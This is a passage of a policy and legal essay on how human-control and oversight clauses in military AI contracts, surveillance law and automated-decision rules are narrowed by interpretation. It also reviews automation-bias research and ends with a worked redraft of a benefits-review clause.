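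Classifiers also have limited information. A classifier might detect a request to rank targets, but according to a source quoted by Transformer, it could not confirm that a person reviewed the decision before the strike. That review takes place outside the software. The same problem arises with surveillance, because a request to search a list of phone numbers may not show whose numbers they are or how the Pentagon obtained them.

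Contract documents that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit show the pressure on these safeguards. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes one version of the Pentagon's contract with OpenAI that called for models with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says that this was a draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the statement, and the Pentagon says the phrase is not in any active contract with the company. The denials may well be true, but the document still suggests what the Pentagon wanted. The 27 February agreement for classified networks has a section with the same heading, but the government blacked out all of that section's text.

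The agreement also has a section called "System Oversight", according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (The Intercept, 2026). The section could contain stronger protections than anything OpenAI has published, but the government blacked out its text too. The released documents on Google and xAI have no such section. This is weak evidence about the companies' final terms, because the government had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

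OpenAI adds that staff with security clearances will be "in the loop". The phrase usually means that a person must approve a use before it happens, but nothing published requires that of these employees. Under the contract, OpenAI's engineers help the military set up and use the system, sometimes at combat commands. They may notice and report a forbidden use, but their job is also to make the system work for the people they are watching.

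OpenAI says it could end the contract if the Pentagon broke the terms. Tillipman doubts that this would help much. Under ordinary federal contracts, a company in a dispute usually has to keep working and seek money later. Anthropic's 2025 deal was an "other transaction" agreement, a flexible type of contract outside the main purchasing rules. A company's right to leave such a deal depends on what it negotiated. OpenAI has not said which type it signed. It would also be ending the contract after the misuse had happened, and the government might resist. The Washington Post reported that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using Claude, the administration would have used its legal powers to keep the model until it had a replacement.

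### Google's agreement

Google signed its own agreement for classified work in April 2026. Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026) relays a Reuters report, itself based on The Information, that the Pentagon may use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The table compares these terms with those of the other two companies.

| | Anthropic's terms | OpenAI's published clauses | Google's agreement, as reported |
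|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No use for lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where existing rules require human control | Not for weapons without appropriate human supervision and control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, "consistent with applicable laws" | Not for domestic mass surveillance |
| Company's power to object | Reportedly sought the power to enforce its limits | Runs its own safety software; any right to block lawful uses is unpublished | No veto over lawful government decisions |

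Google's weapons wording has one advantage over OpenAI's in that it mentions human control directly, so the limit still applies if no other rule requires control. But "appropriate" is as open here as it is in Directive 3000.09, and without a veto Google cannot stop the Pentagon from acting on its own interpretation of the word. A Google spokesperson called the arrangement a "responsible approach" to supporting national security.

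On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. According to The Commercial Dispatch, a person familiar with one of these agreements said it called for human oversight whenever the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. The report did not name the company. With eight suppliers, the Pentagon has less reason to accept any one company's limits. Altman had already told his staff to expect a competitor, probably xAI, to offer the government "whatever you want".

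### Changes since March

OpenAI's published account shows no new clauses after 2 March. In a July letter to Hegseth, Democratic senator Warren (2026) asked whether OpenAI's terms on 1 May were the same as those on 28 February, and whether the contracts allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". She also asked for the full text of all eight agreements by 20 July and complained that the Pentagon had given Congress no meaningful details.

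In September OpenAI told The Intercept that its signed agreement reflects its red lines, including "no use" of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The published clause is narrower. It bans using the technology to direct such weapons independently, and only where another rule requires human control. If OpenAI obtained a complete ban, it is in a part of the contract that neither side has released.

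## What the cases share and what they predict for human-control clauses

The Pentagon's 1982 definition of "collected" and OpenAI's 2026 weapons clause both let the Pentagon decide when a limit on its own conduct applies. In most of the cases, someone interpreted one word in a way that satisfied the rule but avoided the duty. The table sorts the cases by the effect of that interpretation.

| What the reading did | Case | Word | Result so far |
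|---|---|---|---|
| Started the duty later | Military intelligence manuals | "collected" | Pentagon replaced it in 2016 |
| Started the duty later | NSA alert list | "archived" | Judge rejected it in 2009 |
| Protected fewer people | Notices to defendants | "derived from" | Justice Department sent a few notices |
| Protected fewer people | Section 702 | "target" | Appeals courts upheld incidental collection |
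| Gave the act another name | Libya and Iran | "hostilities" | No court has ruled |
| Gave the act another name | FBI participants filter | "query" | Justice Department rejected it in 2025 |
| Gave the act another name | SCHUFA credit scores | "decision" | EU court rejected it in 2023 |
| Gave the act another name | British weapons policy | "autonomous" | Ministry dropped the definition |
| Stretched a limiting word | Phone records programme | "relevant" | Appeals court rejected it in 2015 |
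| Took a form for the substance | US tax penalties | "approved" | Tax Court accepted it in 2025 |
| Took a form for the substance | Cigna | "review" | Lawsuit continues |
| Took a form for the substance | Lavender | "examine" | Israeli military disputes the account |
| Used a person's presence as an exit | Uber | "solely" | Dutch appeal court rejected it for three drivers |
| Used a person's presence as an exit | New York City hiring law | "substantially assist" | City still applies it |
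| Tied the limit to the agency's own rules | OpenAI weapons clause | "requires human control" | Untested |
| Covered only intended acts | OpenAI surveillance clause | "intentionally" | Untested |

Some cases belong in two groups. The IRS, for example, accepts both late signatures and quick ones. Officials weakened most of the other rules by reading a key word narrowly, such as "query" or "hostilities", but they weakened the limit on what the government could demand by reading "relevant" broadly.

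The NSA's 2011 rules for Section 702 material also narrowed who was protected. Granick explains that the rules safeguarded messages between lawyers and clients only if the client was under indictment. But attorney-client privilege also covers civil cases and begins with the first conversation. The government apparently broadened the safeguards in 2017 after a public outcry.

### Why some readings lasted

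Narrow readings lasted longest when the people they harmed couldn't challenge them in court. The government's reading of "relevant" lasted seven years in secret, but only about two more years once the ACLU could sue.

Secrecy does not explain every case. Koh defended his reading of "hostilities" at a public Senate hearing, but judges have dismissed the lawsuits that might have tested it. New York City's definition of a hiring tool is public too, yet an applicant cannot find out how much weight an employer gave her score.

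The remedies also differ. The IRS can lose the whole penalty because of a late signature, but the NSA did not lose its phone records programme for misreading "archived".

It also matters who gains. Cigna saved money and FBI agents saved time, and most of the people harmed did not know about it. Both parties to the OpenAI contract can benefit from vague wording, because the company can tell the public it has red lines while the Pentagon stays free to act. The Ohio woman whose location data an Army unit might search is not a party to the contract.

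### Theories of compliance

Tax lawyers have used similar methods for decades. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, calls this "creative compliance", obeying the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. British employers avoided national insurance, a payroll charge, by paying bonuses in shares. When the government extended the charge to anything traded on a recognised exchange, employers switched to fine wine. After the FBI shut down one filtering tool, it reportedly used another, which looks similar, though the details are still secret.

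McBarnet's best example is the word "subsidiary". British law required a company to include its subsidiaries' debts in its accounts. A firm counted as a subsidiary if the parent owned more than half its shares or controlled who sat on its board. A parent could split the shares equally with its bank and let each side appoint half the directors, but give its own directors two votes each. The parent then controlled every decision, but the firm was not legally a subsidiary, so its debts stayed out of the parent's accounts. In 1989 Parliament adopted a broader test based on actual control.

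McBarnet thinks detailed rules are especially easy to avoid because they give lawyers a recipe. The oversight cases only partly support her, since "appropriate levels of human judgment" is very vague and has still left the Pentagon wide discretion. Her observation that a claim of compliance often succeeds "simply because it is not contested" fits the cases better. It applies even more strongly to agencies than to taxpayers, because an agency often writes the definition and is the first to judge whether it has complied.

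Courts can make the problem worse by treating an organisation's procedures as proof that it obeys the law. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, studied 1,024 federal opinions in employment discrimination cases from 1965 to 1999. Judges increasingly treated the mere presence of grievance procedures or anti-harassment policies as evidence that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the plaintiffs had little power and when the judges had to rule on unobservable features of the organisation.

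Disputes over human review often meet both conditions, because a driver or patient is suing a large company over how much attention its staff paid. The Amsterdam District Court accepted Uber's written protocol as evidence of real intervention, as Edelman's theory predicts. The appeal court's reversal shows that judges can also require more than a written protocol.

Schlanger's *Intelligence Legalism and the National Security Agency's Civil Liberties Gap* (2014) explains why an agency full of lawyers may still not protect privacy well. Under what she calls "intelligence legalism", agencies treat their rules as law, courts enforce some of them and lawyers gain influence. Officials then ask whether they can legally act, but seldom whether they should. In her Just Security preview of the article, *The Problem With Legalism in the Surveillance State*, she notes that more than a dozen offices worked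 on compliance or civil liberties, but only two weighed policy. She still credits the system with correcting the lawlessness of earlier surveillance.

A reply published by Just Security raises the question of whether legalism is the agencies' moral code or only a "smokescreen" for what they already want to do. If officials sincerely follow rules, a better definition in a new rule will change what they do, but if the rules are only cover, they will look for the next gap. The evidence leans towards Schlanger's view that the legalism is sincere. The NSA ended bulk collection of phone records under the 2015 Act, and it has not resumed "about" collection since Congress banned it, though Judge Walton's suspicions about the alert list point the other way.

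### Five predictions

If these theories are right, agencies and companies will read the new human-control clauses in predictable ways. Each of these predictions could prove wrong.

- **"Select".** Militaries will say that an operator selected the targets by approving an area, a time and a type of target, and that the weapon merely found them. The sign to watch for is a manual or purchasing document that calls such a weapon semi-autonomous. The prediction fails if a revised Directive 3000.09 sends these weapons to the senior review.
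- **"Engage".** The Pentagon will apply this word only to the final release of force, and call software that ranks targets and assigns weapons to them "decision support". The sign is targeting software that enters service without the senior weapons review. If the Pentagon puts such software through the review, the prediction is wrong.
- **"Human control".** Governments will define control as the ability to switch a system off or correct it later. The sign is a new directive that borrows "corrective action" from Trump's June memorandum. A directive that requires someone to be able to stop an attack already under way would contradict the prediction.
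- **"Review".** Organisations will prove that a review took place with a signature, a click or the time a file stayed open. The sign is a set of logs in which almost every review is long enough and almost none changes the result. The prediction fails if courts or regulators regularly reject reviews that have complete paperwork because the reviewer had no time to read the file.
- **"Human involvement".** Many businesses will decide that their reviewers meet California's three-part test, so they will give fewer notices about the same software there than in Colorado. The sign is a company that notifies applicants in Colorado but not in California. If such companies give notice about equally often in both states, the prediction is wrong.

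The last prediction is the easiest to check, because applicants can compare the notices they receive once both states' rules apply.

The meaning of "engage" may matter most in practice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes an American unit of 20 people that used targeting software called Maven Smart System and performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. If "engage" covers only the last step of targeting, the rules will not cover the stage where software has replaced most of the human work.

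### When the reviewer is real

A clause can keep its intended meaning and still fail, because even a conscientious reviewer may miss the machine's mistakes. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policy documents, including 23 laws and bills. One was a Washington State law that allows agencies to use facial recognition in high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review". Green concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what such policies ask. The policies then make faulty systems look safe and let agencies blame junior staff for the errors. Even so, a human in the loop is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI, according to Spatola (2026) in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*.

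One experiment with 27 radiologists supports Green's concern. They read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, wrong suggestions cut the accuracy of very experienced radiologists from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced radiologists from 79.7% to 19.8%. The review cautions against applying these figures directly to hospitals, because the researchers simulated the AI.

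Doctors also did poorly at the more ordinary task of checking AI-drafted messages to patients. In a 2025 study cited in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), they caught only about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. Effort seems to be part of the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected the AI's errors less often when a correction took extra work.

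Pathologists were harder to mislead in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw the AI's advice. In 560 assessments, they abandoned a correct judgment after wrong advice 38 times, or about 7%, and corrected a mistake after right advice 29 times. The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 include cases where the AI was right. Time pressure did not make pathologists abandon correct judgments more often, but it made the resulting errors larger.

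Better AI may make reviewers less alert, because a reviewer who has seen many correct answers has little reason to expect the next one to be wrong. Kahn and her co-authors cite earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

The largest test of professional reviewers is *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a study from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. In 2023 the researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, for a job or a loan. Some worked alone, some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from one that favoured men and Germans.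 The researchers told the last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory AI as the fair one. Those who worked alone tended to favour women, while those with the discriminatory AI favoured men. But even when the AI gave one applicant a clearly better grade, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

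These reviewers overruled the software constantly, yet its discrimination still affected their choices, so counting overrides is not a reliable way to detect token reviews. An auditor would have to check whether reviewers rejected the right recommendations. In follow-up interviews, participants saw their role as representing their employer and put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination, although the AI Act relies on such oversight as a safeguard.

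Even willing reviewers may misunderstand the job. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people assigned to oversee an AI that graded tests mostly started grading the tests themselves. This is careful but saves no time, so an employer would be tempted to stop it.

A fast review can be a good one if the software helps people check the evidence. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested a tool for checking debt cases in which the defendant never responded to the lawsuit. The tool cited its evidence, and reviewers who used it were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and spent more than 25% less time on each requirement.

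Training may also help. Kahn and her co-authors gave 236 cadets at the West Point military academy a target identification task, then offered advice and a chance to reconsider. The cadets relied on the AI more appropriately than similar members of the public did. But the survey took a median of 12 minutes and the cadets were in no physical danger, and the researchers acknowledge they cannot prove training made the difference.

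Green's conclusion is therefore somewhat too sweeping, but his main point holds. Lawmakers cannot assume that a human reviewer will catch errors just because the law requires one. Most of the evidence comes from artificial tasks, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, so an agency would have to test its own reviewers on its own cases.

### The limits of arguing from known cases

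The cases became known through leaks, lawsuits, inspections and officials who reported their own agency's mistakes, so they are not a random sample. An agency that interprets a rule's terms fairly and follows the rule leaves nothing for a journalist to report. The cases therefore show how oversight rules fail, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

Some failures probably also remain hidden. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, sued the NSA in 2015 over its scanning of internet traffic. The government had told the FISC it collected "web activity", but argued in the lawsuit that this phrase might not include visits to websites such as Wikimedia's. As Granick recounts, a district court ruled for the government in 2019, partly because Wikimedia could not prove the NSA had copied its traffic. The court did not decide whether the surveillance was lawful.

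The evidence for individual cases also varies in quality. Kahn and her co-authors, citing later reporting, think the claim that Israeli officers had only seconds to check Lavender's targets was probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of certainty commanders were willing to accept. If so, Lavender is a poor example of a token review, although the commanders would still need to defend their standard. The eight groups in the table are broad enough to fit almost any argument about a word, so it proves little that every case fits one of them. The predictions are a better test.

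The inference is weakest for weapons, because most of the corrections in the table came from a court or a government lawyer, and weapons rules rarely reach a judge. The family of someone killed by a drone may never learn whether an operator selected the target, so a narrow reading of "select" could last for decades without anyone outside the military noticing. But unlike insurers and intelligence agencies, armies have a reason to want control, because a weapon that picks the wrong target can kill their own soldiers.

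## Drafting that held and drafting that did not

No wording can make a reviewer pay attention, but good drafting can make a narrow reading of a rule harder to adopt and easier to challenge. The cases contain eleven drafting techniques. Most worked in one place and fell short in another, and the evidence for each is weak because other things usually changed at the same time.

### Choosing the trigger

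A duty is harder to postpone if it starts at the first event that leaves a record. Under the Pentagon's 2016 manual, information counts as collected when an agency receives it, which a server log can show, whereas under the 1982 rules it counted only once an employee accepted it for use. The Department of Defense's *Fact Sheet* (2016) explains that because information now counts as collected at once, the agency gets longer than the old 90 days to evaluate it, in some cases up to 25 years. This weakens the limit less than it seems to, because under the old rules an agency could already hold material for more than 90 days before anyone evaluated it. Still, drafters who make a duty start earlier should expect the agency to ask for something in return.

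Congress blocked the obvious misreadings of "specific selection term" by listing things that would not qualify, such as a zip code. This ended orders for everyone's records, though the government still received hundreds of millions of records a year. Lists also go out of date, and an agency can argue that anything not listed is allowed. Lists of exemptions do more harm, as with Colorado's exclusion for software that only summarises information.

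A clause that exempts any system with a person in it is easy for companies to exploit. *Humanwashing* (2026) argues that such exclusions reward an organisation for claiming a human in the loop without explaining what the person does. An article in the National Law Review points out that enough human involvement lets a business avoid California's "burdensome compliance activities". The EU's AI Act and Colorado's law can apply even when a person has the final say, so adding a nominal reviewer does much less to help a company avoid them. However, this also removes one reason for businesses to pay for careful reviewers.

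If a clause borrows another rule, the drafters should specify which version. OpenAI's published weapons ban borrows a rule without doing so. One exemption in the Colorado law refers to a Federal Trade Commission rule "as amended", so federal officials could change what Colorado exempts. Citing the rule as it stood on a fixed date prevents this but also preserves the old rule's faults. Drafters could make the dated text a minimum and let stricter later versions apply, although the parties might then argue about which version is stricter.

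A flat ban leaves the least to interpret. The NSA has not resumed "about" collection since Congress banned it in 2024, but the agency had given up the practice seven years earlier, so the ban has not been tested against a determined opponent. Bans that faced such opponents have done worse. The Pentagon refused Anthropic's bans, and Russia and the United States kept "prohibitions" out of the UN mandate on autonomous weapons. Britain loosened its general ban on solely automated decisions into what its data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), calls a "right of challenge with safeguards", Inside Privacy (2026) reports. Because a ban also blocks good uses, it suits only the few acts that nobody should automate, such as launching a nuclear weapon.

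### Giving the duty force

The strongest remedy in the cases is to cancel an act because someone skipped a required step, as judges do with IRS penalties. But a court can enforce only the steps it can check, and it cannot undo a drone strike. For software that takes irreversible actions, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for controls that work while the software runs, such as a confirmation prompt before a high-impact step.

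An outside interpreter helps most when both sides can argue and the public can read the answer. Both conditions held when the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score could be a "decision". The FISC was also an outside interpreter, but it approved the government's reading of "relevant" in secret, with no one arguing the other side. Congress later required the government to release significant opinions, but Baratta found that the March 2026 ruling was still secret in late September, after the 180-day statutory deadline. A stronger rule would bar an agency from relying on an interpretation until it is public, though this could reveal a secret method to the people under surveillance. Outside interpretation is also slow. The credit score ruling came more than five years after the GDPR began to apply.

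Expiry dates force legislators to reconsider a law. The USA FREEDOM Act became law a day after Section 215 lapsed. The lapse of Section 702 has achieved much less, because Congress let existing approvals remain in force. In 2008, Yahoo refused to comply with an order during a similar gap. The Brennan Center (2026) recounts that the FISC made the company comply, and that Congress then strengthened the provision that keeps old orders in effect.

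An expiry date can also remove safeguards. The Congressional Research Service explains that the June lapse repealed the whole title of the surveillance law that contained Section 702. The title's limits still apply to surveillance under the remaining approvals, but they would not automatically apply to a new programme created by executive order. It would be safer to put the expiry date on an agency's exemption or definition, so that the oversight duty survives if the legislature does nothing.

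### Describing the reviewer's work

Drafters can specify what a reviewer must know, read and be able to change, but they can easily leave out the reading, which matters most. The New York State Assembly's *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-Making in Government Act* (2024) would have barred state agencies from using automated systems in many decisions about people without "meaningful human review". The reviewer had to understand the system's risks and limitations and have the authority to approve, deny or modify its decisions, but did not have to read anything about the case. Colorado, by contrast, requires the reviewer to consider the relevant primary evidence. This takes staff time, and a reviewer can still skim the evidence and claim to have considered it.

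Two approvals are better than one if the reviewers work separately. If each misses three errors in ten and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss nine errors in a hundred. But if both start from the same persuasive software output, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the second reviewer will add little. The AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches requires separate checks, but it does not apply yet. Uber also required two employees to agree, but in three of the four drivers' cases this did not convince the Amsterdam appeal court that human involvement was meaningful.

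Logs let an outsider check whether any of this happened. Uber lost those three cases largely because it could not show what its reviewers had contributed. But *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a record can satisfy a logging rule and still be useless for oversight. A log might show that an official opened a case at 10:03 and approved it at 10:05, but not whether the official saw the medical certificate. Colorado requires companies to keep records for at least three years to show that they complied. It lists software versions and change logs as examples, but not the time spent on each case or how often reviewers disagree with the software. Those two figures are easy to collect, but staff can easily manipulate them by leaving files open or rejecting a few unimportant recommendations each day.

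### One clause, redrafted

Suppose a benefits agency uses software to help decide whose payments to stop. The governing law has one sentence on oversight: "A human shall review each AI recommendation before it takes effect." The agency handles 1,000 cases a day and wants to spend as little as possible reviewing them.

The agency's lawyers first argue that the software makes no "recommendation", because it only gives each claimant a risk score and a separate office rule stops payments to anyone who scores above 80. They add that a suspended payment has not stopped, so nothing has taken "effect". The drafters respond by tying the duty of human review to what happens to the payment, which is easier to observe. Once software has scored, ranked, flagged or summarised a case, the agency may not "stop, reduce, delay or refuse" the benefit until a person has reviewed the case.

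When a rule requires "a person" to review the software's output, the agency gives the job to a temporary clerk who is not allowed to disagree with it. So the drafters replace "a person" with a trained official who can reject the output "without anyone's permission".

Next, the official selects 50 cases and presses "confirm". The new draft requires the official to review each case separately, reading the claimant's evidence and recording a decision before seeing the software's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends this order, and also recommends asking reviewers to give reasons whether they agree or disagree with the software.

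The agency assigns all 1,000 cases to one official, who has 28.8 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. A two-minute minimum would require 2,000 minutes of work a day, or just over four officials. But the agency could meet a minimum by adding a delay to the screen, and some cases need only a few seconds. So the drafters choose a limit of 240 cases per official in eight hours. This also allows an average of two minutes per case, but an official can spend 20 seconds on a duplicate claim and ten minutes on a medical dispute. If most cases needed ten minutes, the limit would have to be 48, and the agency would need about 21 officials.

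On busy days the agency skips the reviews and argues that the claimants would have lost anyway. The next draft voids any decision made without a proper review and requires the agency to prove that the review took place. The proof must have been created at the time of the review, because the IRS once gave a court a backdated form. The claimant also receives the record, because people cannot challenge the lack of a review unless they know about it.

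Now the officials complete every step, but nobody knows whether they catch errors. Suppose the software is wrong in 50 of the 1,000 cases and the officials reject 50 results. The totals match, but if only ten of those rejections were right, the officials missed 40 errors and overturned 40 correct results. So the drafters add an outside auditor who re-decides a sample of cases.

Finally, the agency's manual defines "evidence" as the software's summary of the file. The drafters give the last word on definitions to a tribunal. The full text now reads:

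1. The agency may not stop, reduce, delay or refuse a benefit after software has scored, ranked, flagged or summarised the case, or recommended an outcome, until an official has reviewed the case. This applies even if a person makes the final decision.
2. The official must have training in the software's known errors and the power to reject its output without anyone's permission.
3. For each case separately, the official must read the claimant's evidence and record a decision with reasons before seeing any of the software's output. The official may then change the decision but must record why. Approving cases in a batch is not a review.
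4. No official may review more than 240 cases for every eight hours spent on reviews.
5. The agency must log each decision and the documents the official opened, and must send the claimant this record.
6. If the agency cannot prove, from records that date from the review, that an official took these steps, its decision has no effect. It must restore any payment it stopped and decide the case again.
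7. Every three months an outside auditor must decide a random sample of cases afresh, including some in which the official and the software agreed. The auditor must publish how many of the software's errors the officials caught and how many correct results they overturned.
8. The benefits tribunal decides what these words mean, without deferring to the agency, and publishes its rulings.

This text still cannot ensure that officials think carefully. An official can write "insufficient evidence" 240 times a day, and the auditor may not notice for three months. An official can also abandon a correct decision after seeing the software's answer. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

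*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists willingness, along with authority and skill, among the things an overseer needs to act. A law that grants authority and requires training still cannot make a junior official willing to take the blame for overruling the software.

### The case against tight drafting

The redraft removes much of the reason to buy the software, because an official now decides every case from the evidence. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), a study of policing, describes this as a basic contradiction in human review of general-purpose AI, because meaningful oversight takes the time, attention and expertise that the software was supposed to free up. One answer, suggested in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, is to have a person approve each decision only above a certain value or where vulnerable people are involved, and to monitor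 the rest. But the agency could then split one large cut into several small ones to stay below the threshold.

A burdensome duty also gives organisations a reason to avoid it. *AI Agents Under EU Law* warns that if reviews become a bottleneck, organisations will be tempted to reduce the scope of oversight. They may automate fully where the law allows it. The IRS, for example, needs no supervisor's approval for a penalty that its software proposes and nobody contests. Drafters can prevent this by applying the duty to automated decisions too, as the redraft does. Drafters have more trouble when the work moves out of the law's reach. At least one employer stopped using hiring software for jobs in New York City but kept it elsewhere, and two senators proposed an executive order to replace Section 702.

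Detailed rules can encourage box-ticking as well. Congress made 56 changes to Section 702 in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *The surveillance law Congress can't quit* (2026), and two years later supporters and critics could not agree on what the resulting figures showed. More detail would not necessarily have helped. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) points out that such rules can always be made more specific, for example by prescribing the overseer's skills and the maximum length of a shift. As an alternative, it discusses testing whether the oversight works, which is the auditor's purpose in the redraft.

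Precise wording also goes out of date. The Pentagon took 34 years to replace its 1982 definition of "collected". The redraft's list of things software might do to a case could be outdated much sooner, for example if the agency starts using AI to interview claimants.

Strict requirements may be repealed before they take effect. New York's 2024 act would have required human review from late 2025. In February 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment that removed the requirement, according to the newsletter Byte Back. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 822*, requires state agencies to publish a list of the software they use for employment decisions, and the state to keep an inventory of their AI systems.

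The legislature then passed the New York State Senate's *S. 7599-C* (2025), which extended almost the same definition of "meaningful human review" to local governments but left out the ban on using systems without such a review. The bill required impact assessments for tools "permitted under" another section, but that section only required agencies to publish a list. An agency could have argued that nothing in the law required human review. Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, according to BillTrack50's *NY S07599* (2025). Eight weeks later, according to BillTrack50 (2026), she signed the New York State Senate's *S. 8831* (2026), which repealed the definition.

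Colorado likewise replaced its 2024 AI law weeks before it was due to take effect, with a regime that the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) calls "lighter-touch". New York's original ban covered any state function with a material effect on people's rights, safety or welfare, and that breadth may have worried agencies more than the wording did. The repeals therefore do not show that precise definitions were the problem.

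### Where a flexible standard worked better

European judges could examine the human role in automated decisions more closely than American tax judges could under an exact rule, because the GDPR leaves "decision" and "solely" undefined. The Court of Justice could consider how strongly a credit score determined the outcome, and the Amsterdam appeal court could consider what Uber's reviewers had contributed. The American rule required a signature by a deadline, and enforcing it secured timely signatures but not necessarily meaningful review.

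The AI Act's requirement that people be able to "effectively" oversee a system could work in the same way. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that meeting this requirement takes more than a human in the loop, because a person who rubber-stamps the output provides no meaningful oversight. Rubber-stamping would satisfy a law that only required a person to approve each result.

Flexible standards also have drawbacks. The Uber drivers had to go to an appeal court before anyone examined the reviews properly, and in the meantime organisations apply a loose standard unevenly. In Britain, the ICO (2026) found evidence that organisations implement "meaningful human involvement" inconsistently. Its draft guidance should help, since the public could comment on it and, according to the law firm Wiggin, it defines "decision" broadly.

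Vague terms have mostly favoured the agency when there is no strong outside body to interpret them. No court has ruled on the meaning of "hostilities", and the Pentagon decides for itself which levels of human judgment are "appropriate". Drafters of rules on weapons and secret surveillance therefore have more reason to accept the drawbacks of precise wording, and to require things an inspector can check, such as a record of who approved each target and whether anyone could have stopped the attack. For benefits, loans and jobs, where people can learn of a decision and sue, drafters can define broadly which decisions the rule covers and be specific about the reviewer's duties and the records.
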